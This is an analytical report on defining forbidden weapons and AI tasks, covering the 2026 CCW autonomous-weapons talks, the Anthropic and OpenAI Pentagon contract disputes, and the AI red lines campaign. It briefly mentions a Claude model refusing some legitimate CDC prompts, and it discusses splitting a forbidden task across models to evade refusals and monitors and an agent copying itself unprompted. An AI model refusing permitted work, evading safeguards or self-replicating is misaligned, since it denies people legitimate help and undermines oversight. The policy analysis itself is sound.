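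At the last session, which began on 31 August 2026, delegates argued over much the same words as the mine treaty's parties had. Ireland opposed adding "designed to", calling it another loophole, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force". New Zealand worried that this would narrow the text too far, because the draft also covered weapons that destroy objects or injure people without killing them.

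Before the group adopted its report, its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of" and "does not turn on the purpose for which a system was designed", according to a United Nations transcript. He added that the group had considered but not adopted wording based on purpose or primary function. When he invited comments, only Türkiye spoke. It first said that it would not discuss the paragraph, but later called the definition descriptive and open to future change.

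This is clearer than anything the mine treaty's negotiators left behind. Australia asked for a similar understanding in Oslo and got no response, and the record of this comes from a campaigner. Here, the chair spoke for the group in a formal meeting. But he was explaining a working definition in a non-binding report, and the text allows governments to exclude types of weapon later.

The definition also has an exception for weapons used against a specific target or "specific group of targets" that people chose before the attack. The chair's example was "a particular formation that the personnel identified". A weapon given only a category, such as "tanks", still falls under the definition if it picks which tanks to hit. The exception would plausibly cover SMArt 155 when an observer has seen the tanks, but not when gunners fire it into a valley where they expect to find some. The shell has the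 same capabilities in both cases, so the exception fits awkwardly with a test of capability.

Brazil, Pakistan and Ireland objected that the exception takes no account of time or distance. An observer's information becomes less reliable the longer a weapon searches. A column moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be 60 kilometres away after two hours, and a drone sent to attack it might find other vehicles on the same road. Bangladesh and several other delegations preferred "a group of specific targets", to make clear that a person must have chosen each target. The chair kept his word order and explained how he interpreted it.

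### One munition, three modes

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area and then dives into a target. One such munition could have three settings. In the first, an operator watches the video and chooses the target. In the second, the munition chooses the target and the operator has ten seconds to veto the attack. In the third, the munition chooses the target and attacks without the operator's involvement.

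| Definition | Operator chooses | Operator may veto | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Directive 3000.09, by mode used | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, with supervision | Autonomous |
| China's list | Outside | Outside | Outside, unless it also has the other traits |
| Geneva text, on the chair's reading | Probably inside, because of the third mode | Inside | Inside |

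The second mode can turn into the third without any change to the software. If one operator supervises 20 of these munitions and each proposes a target every two minutes, a proposal arrives every six seconds on average, and the operator often has to judge two at once. Many attacks would go ahead because the operator ran out of time to veto them. A rule that accepts a veto as human control would therefore also need to limit how many weapons one person supervises.

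An inspector who opened the crate would find the same airframe, camera and warhead whichever mode the army planned to use. If the munition had no radio link, the inspector would know that nobody could choose or veto a target after launch. The presence of a link would prove much less, because the software might attack without waiting for an answer. Inspectors could learn more by flying the munition over decoy vehicles and jamming the link to see whether it attacks. But the owner could remove the third mode before the test and reinstall it afterwards, much as the Army could have restored Spider's override. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, points out that inspectors could count chemical weapons, whereas algorithms leave few physical traces. Governments may also refuse to give inspectors access. Türkiye told the Geneva meeting that nobody should read the report as requiring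 states to share source code or training data.

A law could judge the munition by the mode its operator used or by all the modes it has. Judging by use lets the army keep the third mode and promise not to switch it on. The army would be most tempted to break that promise when the enemy jams the radio link, because the first two modes then stop working. In the model of gaming above, the redesign cost *r* is close to zero, since an operator only has to change a setting. Investigators would also depend on flight logs kept by the army.

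Judging a weapon by its available modes avoids this problem, and the mine treaty treats stockpiled mines this way. But this test could forbid an army to keep a munition that operators always control, and it leaves unclear what "available" means. A software update might give many drones with a camera and a processor a third mode. The word "adaptable" in Italy's mine law would probably cover them. Britain's old complaint that "capable of" covers almost everything would be stronger here than it was for mines.

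Whether a rule should apply to the modes installed on a weapon or to the mode in use can reasonably depend on how strict the rule is. If a treaty bans a kind of attack outright, such as machines hunting people, it makes sense to ban installing a mode for that attack as well, because an army has no lawful use for it. If the treaty only limits when and where a weapon may act alone, the mode in use matters more.

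### Forbid some, regulate the rest

Many governments and campaigners support a two-tier treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The experts' draft of December 2025 had this form. It forbade, for example, using autonomous weapons that are "inherently indiscriminate" or that nobody can use in compliance with the laws of war. A maker could not escape such a rule by redesigning a weapon without removing the harm, but the draft's prohibitions mostly repeated existing law.

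The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons "designed or used in such a manner to be triggered by" people's "presence, proximity or contact", a phrase taken from the mine treaty. The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents" a person. The ICRC doubts that a machine could reliably recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, and it fears that police forces and criminals would also acquire such weapons.

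Adding "used" to "designed" partly settles the question that divided the mine treaty's parties. An army that deliberately sent an anti-tank drone after people on foot would break the rule, whatever the drone was designed for. Other cases would remain unclear, such as a weapon whose heat sensor is meant to detect engines but also reacts to people around a fire. The owner could argue that nobody designed or used the weapon "in such a manner", just as defenders of tilt rods argued that the rods were meant for vehicles.

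A maker might also change the target profile from a person to something a person carries. A drone that searches for rifles or military radios would nominally attack objects, but it would kill whoever was holding them. The ICRC's wording might cover this, since a rifle at shoulder height represents a person fairly well. Drafters could remove the doubt by basing the definition on whom the weapon is likely to hit.

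The ICRC's other proposal would limit the remaining weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars. A bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be back in civilian use by the time a machine attacks it. Earlier drafts included such a restriction, but the draft the ICRC was commenting on did not.

### Human control as the test

The main alternative to banning a category of weapons is to require human control over every attack. Human Rights Watch would combine the two. Its proposed treaty begins with a general duty to maintain "meaningful human control over the use of force", which the organization expects to close unforeseen loopholes. The duty would work as an anti-avoidance clause because it concerns conduct, so it would still apply to a new kind of weapon that fell outside a technical description.

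The word "meaningful" has the drawback of turning the rule into a standard. The December draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to achieve it. It said armies should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" fit it with a self-destruct mechanism.

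A minefield laid by the American Gator system would satisfy several of these measures because its area, number of mines and lifetime are all limited. But nobody controls which person sets off one of its anti-personnel mines, and this lack of control over each attack was what made the mines objectionable. The draft's limit on types of target might still exclude them, but limits on time and space alone would give a commander control only over the operation as a whole.

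Governments also disagree about who should decide what counts as human control. Türkiye said that the wording on control set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. At the September preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, Russia accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its form. Austria warned there against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Austria had experience with this approach, having treated the interpretation of anti-handling devices as a matter for each party in 2002.

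### The case against a treaty

Russia mainly argues that the laws of war already apply in full to these weapons, and that nobody has shown a need for extra restrictions in advance. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm war does to civilians. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Türkiye does not want the experts' work to become the basis for a treaty, and wants to protect research and industry.

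Current military practice gives these arguments some support. According to the ICRC, armies generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles and radars, mostly where no civilians are present, and humans supervise almost all of these weapons. A machine that attacks only radars may well endanger fewer civilians than a bomb aimed by a tired pilot. That advantage seems less likely to carry over to attacks on people, because the machine would have to recognise surrender.

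Supporters of a treaty reply that general rules leave too much open. The history of mines supports them. Armies laid mines across farmland even though the laws of war already prohibited indiscriminate attacks, and it took specific treaties to change what they stockpiled. The ICRC also sees current restraint weakening as armies develop swarms and offensive loitering munitions. Bangladesh made a more self-interested case in Geneva, describing early negotiation as "prudent strategic risk management".

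Trabucco observes that attempts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. This is a reason to negotiate before armies depend on autonomous weapons, but it also suggests that a ban agreed now might lose members later, as the mine ban did when five countries came to fear Russia.

### The votes and the Review Conference

In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5. The United States, which had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, joined Russia in voting against it. Support rose slightly in 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These votes commit governments to little. Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, JURIST's *UN arms conference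 falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. That count is lower than the vote totals partly because the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has only 128 parties.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

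The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and had to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate one by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. But the conference decided by consensus, and supporters made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States. By about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the proposed wording was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

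The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The experts now have an agreed text to work from, which gives the Swiss view some merit. But the mandate no longer guarantees that the instrument will prohibit anything, and any single party can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

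Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of the mine ban did that in 1997 and got a much stronger treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not join it.

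## Forbidden tasks for general-purpose AI: military contracts and proposed global red lines

An inspector can examine an autonomous weapon and find a warhead and a sensor. A general-purpose AI model has no such parts to inspect. It writes text and code, and the same copy can summarise both medical papers and intelligence reports. A rule that doesn't ban such a model altogether therefore has to ban particular tasks.

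It is often impossible to tell from the model's output which task it served. A list of everyone who visited a building last month could help officials warn people about an infection or identify protesters. Someone who wants a forbidden result can also split the work into harmless-looking parts and give them to different models, so that only a person who saw all the requests together could tell their purpose.

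A developer can try to enforce a ban by training the model to refuse, running software that flags or blocks suspicious requests, or making customers promise not to use the model for certain purposes. Splitting a task to evade a ban works best against the first two methods, which mostly judge one request or conversation at a time. A promise covers the customer's purpose however they divide the work, but the developer needs a way to detect breaches.

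### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, relied on promises when it sold to the military. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 the terms for the Department of War permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

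Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see what the department asked Claude to do. The government version had monitoring software that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block anything.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

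Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it. He gave different kinds of reason for the two limits. He argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but argued that today's models are too unreliable for them. The limit on weapons was therefore temporary, but the statement gives no test for when models would be reliable enough for it to be lifted.

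Anthropic's wording had gaps too. Its statement defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", so a weapon that gave its operator a few seconds to veto each attack would arguably fall outside the limit. The statement also doesn't specify how many people surveillance must cover to count as "mass". An agency that profiled 500 Americans one at a time could call this 500 separate investigations, and Anthropic would not have known about it.

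### What "all lawful uses" would have allowed

American law lets the government buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that using AI to analyse huge quantities of such data may amount to mass surveillance, and that the law does not restrict it.

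Before AI, labour costs limited this kind of surveillance, so lawmakers had little reason to forbid it. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to turn one person's purchased records into a profile. Profiling a million people would then take 1,000 analysts about a year. If a model needs one minute per person, 1,000 copies could finish in about 17 hours.

"All lawful uses" would also have included autonomous weapons, because American policy does not prohibit them. Much of that policy is the department's own directive, which the department could have rewritten to widen what the contract allowed without asking Anthropic.

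### The case against limits set by a supplier

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This position has a serious democratic argument behind it, because voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but did not choose Amodei and can't remove him.

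Thayer (2026) makes a practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

One episode supports his point. Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but in an emergency it would have left a military decision to whoever at Anthropic took the call. A ban without exceptions would have interfered less with command, because officers would have known in advance what they could not use Claude for.

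Still, the argument mainly supports buying from another supplier, which Anthropic agreed the department was entitled to do. The government went much further. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the government formally designated Anthropic a security risk under two laws. Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here," on 4 March, the same day Anthropic received notice of the designation.

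### Two courts, two definitions

The litigation depended partly on the definition of a "supply chain risk". One of the two laws covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California held that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after the department installs it.

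The other law, from 2018, covers the risk that any person, not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. The majority held that the definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

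The majority in effect applied a function test. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" together with "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the law covers only subversive acts that use deception. The majority's reading could cover any supplier that openly enforces a restriction the department dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

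The majority also reasoned that Anthropic can influence Claude without a back door, because it shapes each new version through training and the department cannot keep using old versions forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

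The fear has some basis, since training can make a model refuse legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. But the department tests every new version before using it, and Anthropic helped resolve the agency's problem. Neither fact is evidence that a contract term about surveillance would make a model stop in the middle of a battle.

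The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on them. Judge Lin struck down the other designation and blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider order to contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

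Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The department could get round Anthropic's limits without redesigning anything by using another company's product, because the limits applied only to Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announces three "red lines" against using its system for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. The published contract language is looser. It lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then adds restrictions.

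Under the restriction on weapons, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The restriction therefore forbids only what other rules already forbid, and the department buying the system writes some of those rules. OpenAI says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen it. That is hard to find in the published wording, which gives a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date.

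The original surveillance restriction barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". An agency could argue that almost any internal procedure makes monitoring constrained. It could also argue that data anyone can buy are not private. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reports that the clause did not prevent the use of data bought from brokers. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, conceded that the wording "left legitimate questions unanswered" about legal surveillance.

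On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition to the deal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the first deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The new text bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It adds that the department understands this to prohibit "deliberate" tracking, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

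Naming commercial data closes the most obvious gap, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" create another. Tech Policy Press asks how they would affect incidental collection, the collection of data on people an agency was not looking for. Suppose an agency buys the phone locations of everyone in a city to find one foreign spy. The model has to sort through a million Americans' movements, and the agency can say it intended to track only the spy. If the agency keeps the results, it has much of what a deliberate surveillance programme would have produced.

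The part of the contract that covers bought data forbids only intentional surveillance, though the older clause on "unconstrained monitoring" has no such limit. Limiting the ban to intentional surveillance helps the agency, whereas the word "intentionally" in the mine treaty protected civilians because it narrowed an exception.

The table compares the two companies' published terms with a contract that allows all lawful uses.

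| Use of the model | All lawful uses | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's terms from 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling a whole city's residents from bought data | Allowed, on Jain's account | Forbidden | Forbidden, if deliberate |
| Searching the same data for one foreign spy | Allowed | Arguable | Probably allowed |
| Tracking one American with bought data | Often allowed | Probably allowed, as it is not "mass" | Forbidden, if deliberate |
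| Choosing and attacking targets with no human involved | Allowed if policy permits it | Forbidden | Wording allows it if policy does |
| Choosing targets that an operator can veto | Allowed if policy permits it | Probably allowed | Wording allows it if policy does |

OpenAI's terms are wider than Anthropic's in one respect, because they cover surveillance of individual Americans as well as mass surveillance. However, the new clause begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as limiting the ban to surveillance that the law already restricts. Under that reading, though, the mention of commercial data would have very little effect.

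OpenAI is better able to check how its models are used than Anthropic was. It runs the models in its own cloud service, controls the software that screens requests, and involves staff with security clearances. It argues that a model in a data centre cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because they would need the model on board. That is true for a drone that has lost its radio link, but while the link works, a distant model could still choose targets and send them to the weapon.

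The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This is probably the easiest limit to check, because OpenAI can see who has an account more easily than it can judge the purpose of a request, such as one for a map. The public has less information with which to check it. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's "muddled messaging" had raised further questions about its willingness to do what the government wants. Brown himself said that people's safety should not depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies".

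OpenAI's control over its cloud service also gives it more power to interrupt military work than Anthropic had. If the department came to dislike one of OpenAI's safeguards, the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law could apply to OpenAI too. Judge Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

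Contracts like these bind one company and one customer. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, is a campaign for governments to set limits that would apply to every developer of advanced AI. It sought an international political agreement with strong enforcement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, according to *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, the campaign's web page. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a non-profit group, run the campaign.

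The campaign proposed that governments endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meeting in Geneva in July, would then define them in an outcome document. By December, either the General Assembly would invite treaty negotiations or a group of willing states would start them.

Progress has mostly taken the form of meetings. The campaign held six workshops in five countries in six months and reached diplomats from more than twenty. It says the same six concerns came up each time:

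- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control;
- offensive hacking;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- children's safety.

The campaign held an event during the Indian summit but reports no endorsement by governments there. It is unclear whether the Geneva dialogue defined any red lines. With less than four weeks left in 2026, the agreement the campaign wanted seems very unlikely to be reached on time.

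The campaign can cite one red line that rival powers have already agreed on. In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was probably easy to agree to, since neither government had shown much interest in giving those decisions to AI.

The campaign cites the 1997 mine treaty as evidence that medium-sized countries and campaigners can create binding law without the largest military powers. The precedent is weaker for AI because dozens of countries had mines to destroy, while companies in the United States and China make most of the leading models. A treaty without those two countries would not cover most of the developers it was meant to restrain.

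### Three suggested lines

The campaign does not endorse particular lines and leaves their definition to scientists and diplomats. Three of its examples show how much work defining them would take. One would ban systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", another would ban deploying systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction", and a third would ban systems that "deceive users into believing they are interacting with a human" without disclosing that they are AI.

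| Suggested line | Clearly inside | Arguably outside | Harmless but possibly inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication or self-improvement | An AI agent copies itself to a rented server unprompted | An agent rewrites its own training under a blanket approval signed a year ago | A model that could copy itself but is locked away from its own files |
| Weapons assistance | A model guides a novice through making a weapon | Several models each answer one harmless-looking part | A chemistry tutor |
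| Impersonating a human | A chatbot says it is a person when asked | An employee pastes in a chatbot's replies under their own name | A study whose participants agreed to be deceived |

In the first line, "authorization" is the easiest word to exploit. The text does not specify who must authorise what, or how often. A manager could approve all future improvements with one signature, and someone who stole the model could authorise it to copy itself. A stricter rule might require a named official to approve each change, but if an AI agent proposed 200 changes in an eight-hour day, the official would have 2.4 minutes to review each one.

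Regulators need to define "significantly" with a numerical threshold and a baseline. If a developer needed approval only for improvements of more than 5 per cent on an agreed set of tests, ten successive improvements of 4 per cent would each be exempt but would together improve the model by 48 per cent. Regulators could prevent this by measuring every version against the last approved one, although a developer might then dispute the choice of tests.

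Self-replication is easier to measure than self-improvement. Testers can place a model in a sealed network and see whether it gets a working copy of itself running. The result depends on the access they give it, so whether a model counts as "capable of" self-replication depends partly on its security arrangements. A treaty would have to specify the test conditions, just as a rule setting a minimum trigger pressure for mines would have to specify which fuzes it covers.

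The main weakness of the weapons line is that "facilitate" covers too much. Any model that explains chemistry well helps everyone who studies chemistry, including the rare person who wants to make a weapon. Developers would therefore press for a narrower phrase, such as "substantially facilitate". Researchers can test for substantial help by giving harmless stand-in tasks to two groups of novices, only one of which has the model, but the result would depend heavily on what the other group may use. If that group may use older AI models, each new model will seem to add only a little.

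The same line refers to systems that "violate" the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Those treaties bind states, so drafters would need to say which people or companies are responsible for what a model does. They would also need to decide whether a model that has dangerous knowledge but normally refuses to share it counts as facilitating anything. The European Union's 2026 ban on systems that generate sexual images offers one answer by applying where the forbidden result is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate.

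Deciding such cases requires specialists, some with access to secret information. The campaign notes that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the chemical weapons treaty, began listing possible misuses of AI in a report in March 2026. A body like that could judge chemical risks more credibly than a developer. But it could not publish its exact tests without revealing what the dangerous knowledge is, so companies would have to follow a rule without knowing exactly what it prohibits.

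Impersonation is the easiest of the three to police. An inspector can call a company's helpline, ask whether the voice is human and record the answer. But a company could satisfy the word "disclosing" with a line in terms of service that few people read. A better measure would be how many people still believe they spoke to a person after an ordinary conversation. The word "users" leaves another gap, since someone who answers a sales call from an AI voice might not count as one. A consumer protection agency could handle most of these questions without an international body.

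### Whether a list can keep up

The red lines campaign wants clear and verifiable lines, so that a company knows before it builds a system whether the system will be legal. The objection is that people write such lists about dangers they already recognise. American privacy law allowed a city to be profiled from bought data partly because, as Amodei argues, the law has not caught up with AI. A list of forbidden AI tasks written today would probably also allow harmful uses that its writers did not foresee.

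How much this matters depends on how quickly the list can be changed. OpenAI and the department amended their surveillance clause within days, because only two parties had to agree. The European Union needed about nine months from the Council's proposal to add two prohibitions and bring them into effect. The mine treaty's parties have argued about sensitive fuzes since 1999 without changing the treaty's definition. A global AI treaty would be harder to amend, like the mine treaty, unless it let a smaller body update the details.

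Some of the campaign's other examples compare AI with a standard that changes over time, so that the rules don't go out of date. One would restrict hacking systems that find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. A system could then become legal because defenders had improved, which makes sense, but it could also become illegal because they had fallen behind, which its developer could not control. Another would ban using AI to manipulate large populations if its powers of persuasion "demonstrably exceed human expert levels". Unless testing is compulsory, the word "demonstrably" gives developers a reason not to test how persuasive their models are, because without a test they would have demonstrated nothing.

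A broad principle can also cover dangers that nobody has listed. The campaign's "termination principle" would prohibit developing systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control, and splitting a task would not get around it. But broad wording carries a risk, as the supply chain case shows. Congress ended a list of hostile acts with "otherwise manipulate", presumably to cover unlisted forms of sabotage. The government then used those words against a company that had openly refused a contract term.

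The campaign's proposed treaty would combine a list of prohibitions with auditable verification and an independent body to oversee both. Its effectiveness would depend largely on whether that body could run its own tests. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now write their own definitions of dangerous capability. In its framework, for example, OpenAI promises to halt development of a model with "critical" hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The commitment is clear, but OpenAI defines "critical" and can change the definition when a model is close to meeting it.
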